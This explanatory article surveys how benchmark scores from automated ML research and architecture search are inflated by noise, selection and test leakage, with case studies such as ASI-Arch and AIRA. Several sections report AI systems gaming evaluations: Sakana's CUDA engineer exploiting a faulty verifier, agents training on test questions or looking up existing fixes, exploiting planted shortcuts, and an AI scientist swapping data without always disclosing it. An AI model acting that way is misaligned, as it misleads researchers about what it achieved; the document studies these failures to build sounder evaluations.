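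Researchers can estimate the noise from a single run by measuring how much scores fluctuate between its last saved versions. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion weights each, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also fluctuated more between the last saved versions of a single model. The researchers divided the spread of scores between different models by this fluctuation. Small models more often ranked training datasets in the same order as large ones on benchmarks with a higher ratio (a correlation of 0.79). Averaging scores over several saved versions reduced the noise and made small models better at predicting the large models' rankings.

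### Measuring the winner again

The simplest repair is to retrain the winner with new seeds and report the new average. Researchers must leave out the score that made it the winner. If they average that score with one retest, half the inflation from seed noise remains. For the DARTS designs, ten new runs would give an average with a standard error of

$$\frac{0.115}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.04 \text{ points}.$$

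*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that reruns its top few candidates with new seeds and credits an improvement only if it is large enough compared with the measured noise.

Publishing the random seed lets others reproduce a score, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck on that score. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, found that more than half of 85 language-processing papers used seeds in risky ways, such as fixing a single seed so that others could replicate the result.

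If the winner happens to suit the validation data, rerunning it with new seeds does not remove that advantage. Researchers need an untouched test set for that, and they should score only the winner on it. If they test five equally good finalists and report the best score, they inflate the result again, by an average of 1.16 standard deviations of the noise.

Hu and Tang tested a smaller version of this repair. They scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection, which took about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error was as large as a typical gain, so measuring an improvement of a few points would take several hundred questions.

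Research agents can also lose real performance by trusting validation scores. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on Kaggle competitions in which choosing each agent's final entry by its test score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of this difference is real quality that the agents missed, and the rest is another selection effect, since choosing by test score favours entries that were lucky on the test.

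Retesting the winning model can support a claim about that model, but a claim about the search method requires repeating the whole search, since one search may have been lucky. In *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter recommend running every method with several seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. They sometimes needed several runs of the same code to match a published result, which suggests that the original researchers had been lucky.

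### The expected best score at each budget

A best score means little without the number of attempts behind it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best validation score for every budget up to the number of trials actually run. For random search, they estimate this from the existing scores:

$$\hat{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left[\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right].$$

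Here *P̂* is the share of trials with a score in the given range, and the bracket is the chance that the best of *n* draws is exactly *v*. If three trials scored 90, 91 and 94, the expected best of two is

$$90 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 91 \times \tfrac{3}{9} + 94 \times \tfrac{5}{9} = 92.6.$$

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average, because the formula can draw the same trial twice. Averaging over the three possible pairs of different trials gives 93 instead. They also tested the bootstrap, a common way of calculating confidence intervals. With 50 trials, its 95% intervals for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

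Which method scores better can depend on how many settings are tried. Dodge and colleagues tuned two classifiers of film reviews, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten trials, while a convolutional network did better with more. Reporting only the best of the 50 results for each would have hidden this reversal.

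These curves show how validation scores rise with more trials, so they include the selection effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue for testing the candidate the procedure chooses at each budget on fresh data. Their method freezes a shortlist of candidates once the search ends. It then repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result, and averages the scores.

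The formula from Dodge and colleagues also assumes independent trials, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from earlier results. For agents, researchers can plot the best result so far against time and repeat the whole search. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows why the budget matters. In 153 runs, agents based on 18 language models tried to train a small model to a fixed loss in fewer steps, starting from 3,290 steps. The leaderboard ranks each language model by its best validated result.

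| Model | Best result, in steps | Result after 24 hours | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 3,010 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 3,045 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 3,125 | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,058 | 3,100 | 3.4 days |

Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps after 24 hours and by 194 at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was ahead of Kimi K3 after 24 hours but finished behind it. Prime Intellect requires results to pass a statistical noise test, which guards against choosing a lucky seed. The test does not correct for comparing each model's best run, and the order could change if the leaderboard used each model's average run instead.

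## How test information leaks into the search

Retraining a winner with new seeds removes the part of its score that came from luck in training. It does not remove leakage, which is information from the final test reaching the search or the candidate. A leak inflates every rerun too, so the false score looks reliable. Leakage can happen in four ways, each shown here with a made-up example:

- Choosing candidates on the test set: a team trains 20 networks, scores them all on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and publishes the best score. Even if every network's true accuracy is 97%, the winner will score about 97.3% on average, provided the networks make their mistakes independently.
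- Tuning the search method on the benchmark that later judges it: a developer tries ten versions of a search algorithm on CIFAR-10, keeps the version that finds the best networks, and presents its CIFAR-10 result as evidence that the algorithm works in general.
- Exploiting a fault in the scoring code: a program that should sort numbers quickly returns them unsorted, and the scoring code measures the time but never checks the order.
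- Knowing the benchmark already: a language model proposes an excellent solution to an old competition because its training data included the winner's description of it.

### Choosing on the test set

Lindauer and Hutter warn in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* that picking an architecture by its test score makes the reported performance too optimistic. They don't name papers that do this, but say that any five recent NAS papers will probably contain examples of most of the pitfalls they list. In one documented case, Li and Talwalkar chose among four CIFAR-10 trials by test error, which made their results look slightly too good.

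The possible inflation is much larger for research agents. The MLE-bench benchmark is built from past Kaggle competitions. An agent builds a model for each competition and earns a medal if its test score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 24 hours on each of 22 competitions. The agents submitted the candidate with the best score on validation data.

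When the researchers left the search unchanged but made the final choice by test score instead, the share of attempts that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper's main advance, a better agent, raised that share by 8.1 points, from 39.6% to 47.7%. A team could therefore report a larger gain by choosing its final entries on the test set, without improving its agent.

When test scores guided the whole search, the medal rate rose by 9.4 to 16.6 points, depending on the agent. For two of the four agents, using test scores only to choose the final entry produced the full gain. These agents had found better candidates but did not select them when they relied on validation scores.

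The gap also grew during the 24 hours. AIDE's medal rate, as calculated from its own validation scores, kept rising, while its real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting to the validation data.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, blames inconsistent scoring instead. In the earlier setup, agents split the data and calculated validation scores themselves, so a lucky split or a bug could put a poor candidate on top. One bug gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data.

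The new system splits the data once. Agents train on 80% of the labelled examples. A separate program calculates their scores on another 10%, and the agents see only those scores. The last 10% is used only to choose the final entry. The table gives the agents' average percentile among human entrants, where higher is better.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own candidates | 56.8 | 56.3 |
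| Separate program, fixed and hidden data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Choosing the final entry with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with unused data, so the agents had hardly overfitted. Most of the earlier problem therefore seems to have been noise. But the new protocol changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the fixed split, the hidden labels or the separate program helped most.

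### Four pitfalls in AI-scientist systems

AI-scientist systems run experiments and write papers about them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics, and post-hoc selection. Post-hoc selection means running many experiments and reporting the ones with the best test results.

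To rule out prior knowledge, the researchers invented a task in which a model must accept or reject sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". Because they controlled the rules and the labels, they could design each experiment so that bad practice would show in the results.

To test how the systems choose benchmarks, they offered each one 20 datasets with meaningless names and asked it to pick four. Each dataset came with a supposed best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups, compared with 18.0% when the prompt left out the scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice.

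To test for data leakage, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even the correct rule then scores only 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something is wrong. Neither system looked at the test labels during training, but The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in 4 of 20 runs, after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. Its papers did not always mention the replacement.

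The test of metric choice used two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. The test labels were corrupted so that one measure came out lower. There was no evidence that either system tested, Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2, deliberately reported the more flattering measure. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether it was the higher or the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported other measures instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs.

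The last experiment found a clear bias in the step where each system compares finished experiments and picks the most promising. The researchers gave this step five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores. A system that chose by validation score would have made the same choices as before.

| Experiment chosen, in 200 trials | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
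|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore choose partly by test score, and The AI Scientist v2 gives it more weight. How much this inflates their published results is unknown, because validation and test scores rarely disagree so completely in real experiments.

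### Search methods tuned on CIFAR-10

Leakage through developers can improve a search's results even when the search itself never uses the test images. Search algorithms have their own settings, which developers adjust after seeing how well the resulting networks perform. After more than 300 papers had followed Zoph and Le's, most NAS researchers still tested their methods on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank. Lindauer and Hutter compare this to testing on a training set "of two samples".

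Yang and colleagues tested eight methods, mostly with settings chosen for CIFAR-10. Two of them, CNAS and NAO, beat random sampling on CIFAR-10 but did no better than it on the other four datasets. In the worst cases, they did 2.48% and 2.05% worse.

The evidence is weaker for all eight methods together. They beat random sampling 27 times, and seven of those wins were on CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-10 were no different from the other datasets, it would have at least seven of the 27 wins by chance about 18% of the time.

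Settings can also fail on the same dataset when the search space changes, which may be why DARTS did so badly in NAS-Bench-201. Lindauer and Hutter object to retuning the method for each new problem, because this only replaces designing architectures by hand with tuning the search by hand. They argue that time spent on tuning should count as part of the time the method takes.

Years of reusing the same test images have done less damage to claims about individual networks. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites a 2019 study that tested networks on new images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, collected by the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old images mostly carried over. A second study, of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, found little overfitting to the public leaderboards. The result claim for a network is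 therefore often safer than the claim that its search method works in general.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

A fault in the scoring code is especially dangerous in an automated search. Suppose that only one candidate in 1,000 happens to trigger the fault. Among 2,000 candidates, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} = 86\%,$$

and if the fault produces an unusually high score, the search will keep that candidate and build on it. In architecture search, for example, a language model that can see the word it is supposed to predict will get a near-perfect score, which is why ASI-Arch checks its candidates for this error.

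The best-known case concerns CUDA kernels, small programs that perform one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an Nvidia GPU. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolution to write faster kernels. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and saw that the system had found a fault in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, this fault let kernels avoid the check for correct answers.

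Sakana acknowledged the problem in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). It wrote that combining evolution with language models is powerful "but can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

Part of the claim held up, because the system could improve kernels once the fault was fixed. *EvoEngineer* (2025) describes an outside test of the kernels Sakana had released. Their median speed was 0.82 times that of ordinary PyTorch, so the typical kernel made the operation slower, and only 22 tasks counted as successful. Sakana had first reported a median of 1.13 times and 63 successful tasks, but with different scripts, so the figures are not strictly comparable. When the outside researchers fixed the fault and ran the whole system again, it reached a median speed-up of 1.10 times, or about 10%.

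Later that year, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented Sakana's stricter benchmark, which tests each kernel under more varied conditions. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) summarises examples from that paper, including fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times from kernels that worked on the tested inputs but could fail on others of the same kind. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) draws 15 exploit strategies from public reports about a single kernel benchmark, KernelBench.

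### Models that already know the answers

Language models learn from web pages that include benchmark questions, published solutions and discussions of old competitions. This contamination can be hard to detect. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* compared models that had seen benchmark questions during pretraining with models that had not. The contaminated models' advantage faded as pretraining continued and could be close to zero after another 25 billion tokens. It returned during post-training, even though the post-training data contained no benchmark questions. A check for contamination immediately after pretraining could therefore have missed it.

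An agent that trains another model can also put the test questions into the training data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The rules prohibited training on the test questions, and a language model judge inspected the code and data of each run. In one set of evaluations, the judge flagged contamination 23 times across five agents.

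Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them directly. Others copied questions into supposedly synthetic data, or wrote new examples aimed at the questions their model got wrong. Some leaks may have been accidental, since one benchmark's test questions were stored online in a subset labelled "train".

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2%, and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. The programming benchmark HumanEval accounted for only 12 of those runs but 8 of the flags. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to break the rules, but capability alone does not explain the difference, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6%, and had no flags. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, which kept detected leaks out of the ranking, but undetected leaks would still count. The judge can also mistakenly flag a run that followed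 the rules.

Agents with internet access can look up answers during the test as well. In 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix for 63% of the problems it solved. When Cursor blocked access to the code's history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those problems without looking up the answer.

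### Evaluators out of the agent's reach

The most direct defence, used in AI4AI-Bench, is to keep the test data and scoring code where the agent can neither read nor change them. This prevents the agent from copying the answers or editing the evaluator, but every score it receives still reveals a little about the hidden data.

Bertran and colleagues calculated a limit on how much harm these scores can do. Suppose that an agent's final model can depend on the validation data only through the feedback it received, and that *M* different sequences of feedback were possible. With *n* validation examples, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

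$$|\text{validation accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

They told the agent only whether each new model was the best so far, and stopped after 50 models or seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 models in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 examples, and δ = 0.05/7 so that the limit covers all seven improvements at once, the largest possible gap is

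$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 14{,}000{,}000 \times 140)}{10{,}000}} = 0.047,$$

or 4.7 percentage points. The gaps they observed on five classification tasks were smaller, between 0.0 and 1.9 points. Restricting the feedback did not hurt the results either. On all eight datasets they tried, agents did at least as well as when they saw full numerical scores.

Agents that repeatedly saw full scores did not noticeably overfit in these experiments either. But when the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, 38 of 102 models scored more than 10% better on validation data than on unused data.

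A protected evaluator offers no help if the test data themselves contain a shortcut. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted such shortcuts in three prediction tasks and gave agents an evaluator that they could not change. In one task, each example belonged to a source, such as a user or a device, and its target value was

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

The first term is a pattern that a model can learn from the features *x*. The second, *b<sub>e</sub>*, is a fixed offset for source *e* that a model cannot infer from the features. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could estimate each offset by averaging that source's training examples. This improved the public score but did not help with new sources.

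Across the three tasks and seven agents, the judges concluded that 57.1% of runs had exploited a shortcut. On the task with shared sources, the figure was 82.5%. An explicit warning in the prompt reduced the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. It is debatable whether exploiting a shortcut is cheating when the prompt asks only for the best public score, but the score still overstates the model's quality. The remedy is to test the final model on sources, or other groups of related examples, that do not appear in the training data.

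### Data newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised test questions written after its training data ended, so using such questions can change how methods compare. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, independent refinement lost its lead over independent sampling on contests held after the language model's knowledge cutoff, but ten contests are too few to tell whether contamination or chance explains this.

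Fresh data work as a test only for a limited time, because the next model may train on them. They may also be harder or easier than the old data, so a drop in score does not prove that the model had memorised the old questions. Inventing a task, as Luo and colleagues did, avoids the wait for new data, but results on an artificial task may be a poor guide to performance on real problems.

New test data also cannot show where an idea came from. If an agent proposes a technique from a paper in its training data, new test data can confirm that the technique works, which supports the result claim, but it provides no evidence that the agent would have found the technique without the paper. New data also doesn't prevent a team from using the test set to choose among candidates, or a candidate from exploiting faulty scoring code.

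### Auditing the logs

A finished paper usually leaves out failed experiments, so readers cannot tell how its authors chose which experiments to report. Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help in detecting their four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects from the two AI-scientist systems, and half of the projects had the pitfall. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each project had it, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

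| Auditor's accuracy | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. When it had all the material, it caught 78.3% of the faults but also raised a false alarm on 30.0% of the sound projects. False alarms would be a serious problem where faults are less common than in this experiment. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a fault, the auditor would correctly flag about 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 others, so only about 22% of its warnings would be right. The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand, including cases of data leakage, and naturally occurring faults may be easier or harder to spot.

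Logs are useful partly because agents often write down what they are doing. For six of the seven agents in the experiments by Prasad and colleagues, at least 88% of the runs that exploited a shortcut contained signs that the agent had recognised it. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, gave no such sign in 47% of its runs. Logs are also little help when the model remembers a solution from its training, because a remembered answer can look the same as an original idea.

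## Testing published claims of AI-designed architectures

Logs can show how a team ran its search, but it takes further experiments to find out whether a simpler search would have done as well, or whether the new model keeps its lead at full size. Lindauer and Hutter describe many of these experiments for architecture search in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, and most of their advice also applies to research agents.

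### Eight tests

The sequence below follows their checklist and adds three points that matter for agents: logs, larger models and replication by an outside team.

| Test | What to check | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Code and logs | The team has released its training code, its search code and a record of every trial | Both, since outsiders need these to run the other tests |
| Equal tuning | The old model had the same training recipe and as much effort spent on its settings | Result |
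| Random baseline | Random or independent proposals had the same budget and the same evaluation | Method |
| Fresh seeds | The winner keeps its lead after retraining, and a repeated search finds something as good | Result for the retraining, method for the repeated search |
| Untouched test | The final score comes from data that played no part in the search or the choice of winner | Result, and method if the baseline's winner takes the same test |
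| Equal compute | The new model wins with the same training compute, not only with the same amount of data | Result |
| Larger scale | The lead holds in models much larger than those in the search | Result |
| Outside replication | Another team retrains the winner or reruns the search | Result for the retraining, method for the rerun |

This order saves work because if the gain disappears once the old model is trained with the new recipe, nobody needs to run a comparison at a larger scale.

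Lindauer and Hutter's first recommendation is to release code, because important settings are hidden in both the training program and the search program. They advise releasing it as it is, since code promised for after a cleanup usually never appears. They also object to tables that compare papers merely because all of them used CIFAR-10. They define a proper benchmark as one that fixes the dataset, the search space and the training code with its settings.

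A fair random baseline requires a rule for counting compute. Some search methods return a single design, while others train many candidates and return the best. Lindauer and Hutter accept the second approach but count the time it takes as part of the method. They recommend plotting the quality of the best design so far against the compute used. When an AI agent does the search, the total should also include the compute used to run its language model.

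Their checklist also includes ablation studies, which remove or replace one component at a time. For models designed by agents, these studies can separate the effect of a new architecture from that of a new training recipe.

### How ASI-Arch searches

ASI-Arch is a useful test case because its developers made very strong claims and published a lot of data. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) called it the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. The title refers to a famously surprising move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The paper reported 106 "state-of-the-art" architectures, while a later version with a different title reports 105.

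All of these designs are forms of linear attention. Ordinary self-attention compares every position in a text with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times the work. Linear attention keeps a running memory of fixed size, so the work only doubles. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human design of this kind. Gated DeltaNet, also a human design, adds a gate that lets the model clear old information from its memory.

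In each round, a language model rewrites the code of one of the ten best designs so far. It also receives four other good designs, summaries of earlier results and ideas from nearly 100 papers on linear attention. The system trains a version of the new design with about 20 million weights on one billion tokens, and a language model then analyses the outcome for use in later rounds. If the code crashes, the agent receives the error log and has to repair the code.

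The search ranks designs by a fitness score,

$$F = \frac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{loss}) + \sigma(\Delta_{benchmark}) + J\right].$$

The two Δ terms are the design's improvements over DeltaNet in loss and in benchmark accuracy, and σ is an S-shaped curve that maps each one to a value between 0 and 1. *J*, also between 0 and 1, comes from a language model that rates the design's novelty, complexity, efficiency and measured results on a ten-point scale, where DeltaNet scores 5 and Gated DeltaNet scores 10.

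One third of the score is therefore the judge's opinion. A design that the judge rates two points higher gains about 0.07 in fitness, the same as if one of its performance terms rose from 0.5 to 0.7. Liu and colleagues added the judge to stop the search from chasing benchmark scores with poor designs. But a design can be novel without being good, and the search may come to favour designs that appeal to the judge. The measured accuracies don't include the judge's opinion, so they are better evidence for the result claim.

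### From 1,773 experiments to five finalists

| Stage | July 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with about 20 million weights | 1,773 | 1,773 |
| Better than DeltaNet in loss and benchmarks | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Trained with 340 million weights | about 400 | about 150 |
| Counted as discoveries | 106 | 105 |
| Finalists | 5 | 5 |

The first filter was loose, and 76% of the designs passed. The benchmark score at this stage was an average over seven benchmarks, with 500 questions from each. DeltaNet scored 36.23% and Gated DeltaNet 36.60%, a difference of 13 questions out of 3,500. A design could therefore easily pass the benchmark part of the filter by luck.

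The two versions disagree about how many designs went on to the next stage, training at the larger size. If about 400 did, roughly a quarter of them became discoveries, but if about 150 did, the share is 70%. Anyone using ASI-Arch's success rate as evidence would need to know which count is right.

In practice, a design counted as a discovery if it beat Gated DeltaNet at 340 million weights after training on one billion tokens. The leads on the same seven benchmarks ranged from 0.27 to 2.48 percentage points. This is a low bar for "state of the art", because Gated DeltaNet was not the best human design in the July paper's final comparison. The 105 designs also do not amount to 105 successive improvements, because each only had to beat that same model.

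The missing discovery, SpectralContextMixer, is in the July list but not the later one. Its loss in the small test was 5.15, much worse than DeltaNet's 4.57, so it should have failed the first filter.

The published scores can also be used to check the small test, because the later list gives scores at both sizes for 100 designs. At 20 million weights, 23 of them beat Gated DeltaNet by at least two points, and at 340 million these led by 1.2 points on average. Another 36 had led by less than half a point or had done worse than Gated DeltaNet in the small test, and at the larger size they led by 1.4 points on average. Among the listed designs, a high benchmark score in the small test did not predict a high score in the larger one, so the small test seems to have been of little use for picking the best of them. The comparison is somewhat biased against the small test, because the list leaves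 out designs that did badly at the larger size.

### Whether the finalists are better models

The July paper compared the five finalists with human designs, using models with 340 million weights trained on 15 billion tokens. One of the human designs was Mamba2, which also avoids comparing every pair of positions.

| Model | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 46.54% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 47.32% |
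| Mamba2 | 47.84% |
| The other four finalists | 48.18% to 48.34% |
| PathGateFusionNet, the best finalist | 48.51% |

The best finalist led DeltaNet by 1.97 points but Mamba2 by only 0.67. One benchmark, BoolQ, accounts for more than half of the lead over DeltaNet. DeltaNet scored 52.2% on it, and every other model in the comparison scored at least 58%. With eight benchmarks in the average, BoolQ's contribution to the lead is

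$$\frac{60.58 - 52.23}{8} = 1.04 \text{ points}.$$

Longer training also reduced the leads. On the seven benchmarks used in the search, ContentSharpRouter led Gated DeltaNet by 1.32 points after one billion tokens and by 0.98 after 15 billion. FusionGatedFIRNet's lead fell from 1.92 points to 0.82. The selection effect probably explains some of the decline, but a real advantage may also have faded with training.

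The later version adds a test at 1.3 billion weights, about 65 times the size of the models in the search. Many architecture searches never attempt such a serious test of scale. The best finalist gained 0.97 points over the baseline. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on benchmarks the search had used, but only 0.29 on new ones. The new benchmarks come closest to an untouched test, so 0.29 is the better estimate of how much the designs improve general performance.

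Even 0.29 points may be noise. One of the new benchmarks, a reading test called QA4MRE, apparently has only 120 questions, because its reported scores all fit multiples of 1/120. The full evaluation includes seven accuracy benchmarks that were not part of the search score. If these seven count equally and the baseline had happened to answer three more QA4MRE questions correctly, the average gain would fall by

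$$\frac{3}{120} \times \frac{1}{7} = 0.36 \text{ points},$$

which is more than the whole gain. Averaging over five finalists does not help here, because all five are compared with the same baseline score.

Another warning sign is that Gated DeltaNet scored below DeltaNet at this size, though it had been ahead in the smaller tests and counted as the much better design on the judge's scale. Noise may be as large as the differences between these models, or the training settings may not have suited Gated DeltaNet. Either way, a lead of less than a point over one of these models is weak evidence.

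The settings are also a problem for the equal-tuning test. Liu and colleagues describe one training recipe for all models, with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, which removes the most obvious source of unfairness. But the search tried 1,773 designs with essentially this recipe and kept those that did well with it, while DeltaNet was not adapted to it. Tuning the learning rate separately for DeltaNet and each finalist would settle whether the recipe favored the finalists, and would need only a few dozen runs.

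The finalists also train more slowly. They process 18 to 32% fewer tokens per second than the baseline, so in the time that a finalist needs for its training data, the baseline could train on

$$\frac{1}{1-0.18} = 1.22 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{1}{1-0.32} = 1.47$$

times as much. A rough calculation suggests what the extra data would be worth. At 340 million weights, DeltaNet's average on the seven search benchmarks rose from 41.2% after one billion tokens to 48.8% after 15 billion. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, 22% more data would add

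$$\frac{48.8-41.2}{\ln 15} \times \ln 1.22 = 0.6 \text{ points},$$

and 47% more would add 1.1. The real benefit is probably smaller, because returns usually diminish as training goes on. Even so, equal training time could cancel most of the finalists' average gain of 0.77 points. Better-optimised code might make the new designs faster, but until someone writes it, the equal-compute test does not favour them.

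Two of ASI-Arch's safeguards also support the designs. It checks new code for errors that reveal the next word, and it discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below the baseline's, since such a large gain suggests a leak. A leak that produced a smaller gain could still escape the 10% limit. The best loss on the list at 20 million weights was only 6% below DeltaNet's, so the later version's causality check, which looks for this kind of leak, is valuable.

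The later version also tests variants of three other model families at 340 million weights. Average accuracy rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA, the weakest of the three. Only the GLA gain is large, and each gain is calculated from a single score per model.

The finalists are probably slightly better than DeltaNet when trained on the same data. The results do not show that they are better for the same compute, or better than a carefully tuned human design.

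### Whether ASI-Arch beats a simpler search

The later version compares ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, an open-source code-evolution system. This comparison is directly relevant to the method claim, which the July paper supported mainly with comparisons to human designs. But OpenEvolve is itself fairly elaborate, and a simple greedy rule beat it in experiments by Zou and colleagues on machine-learning research tasks. Beating OpenEvolve therefore doesn't show that ASI-Arch would beat simple sampling.

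Liu and colleagues also repeated the whole search twice, which few developers of such systems do. They used a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and each rerun produced 120 results. The best fitness scores, before division by three, were 2.52 and 2.43, so the search reaches a similar score when it starts again.

The reruns measure consistency, but a random search can be consistent too. The best score so far tends to rise as any search tries more designs, whether or not it learns from earlier ones. In the first rerun, the best score was 2.35 after 20 results and still 2.35 after 100, and reached 2.52 only in the last 20. In a third run, GPT-5.5, rather than people, selected the background papers, and the best score reached 2.55 by the 80th result. This suggests that ASI-Arch does not depend on a reading list compiled by people, though one run of each kind is not enough to tell which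 list is better. All of these scores include the judge's opinion.

The experiments contain no random baseline. A suitable baseline would give the same language model DeltaNet's code and the same papers, but no results from earlier rounds, and ask for each new design independently. The designs would then go through the same filters. If the finalists were as good as ASI-Arch's, the language model, the papers and the choice of starting point would account for the quality of the designs, rather than evolution.

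Such a baseline would not need another 1,773 experiments. The first stage took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per design, so a random run as long as one of the reruns would take about

$$120 \times 5.6 \approx 680 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

The developers released the framework and the discovered architectures, so an outside team could run this comparison. The comparison with OpenEvolve gives the method claim some support, but the most important test is still missing.

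### AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published by researchers at Meta in May 2026, describes two systems and presents them as a step towards AI that improves itself. In AIRA-Compose, eleven agents arrange existing building blocks. They have 24 hours to test combinations in models with millions of weights, and the researchers then enlarge the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. AIRA-Design works at a lower level, with 20 agents that write new attention mechanisms and training scripts.

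AIRA-Compose produced 14 architectures, some based on the Transformer and others mixing it with Mamba layers. At 1 billion weights, these did better than Llama 3.2, an ordinary Transformer from Meta, with average accuracy 2.4% higher for AIRAformer-D and 3.8% higher for AIRAhybrid-D. The tests at several sizes support the result claim, since the designs kept an advantage in models hundreds of times larger than the ones the agents tried.

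The best evidence on the method claim is a comparison with Composer, the conventional search on which AIRA-Compose builds. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) also searched with small models and enlarged the winners, and its designs improved accuracy over Llama 3.2 by about 2% at most. That search used no agents, and its best gain was not far below the 2.4% of AIRAformer-D, though the two papers may have tested accuracy differently. Pepe and colleagues report that their designs consistently beat Composer's at 1 billion weights. Crediting the agents with that difference would require knowing that both searches had the same building blocks and budget. A comparison with random combinations of those blocks, enlarged in the same way, would test the claim more directly.

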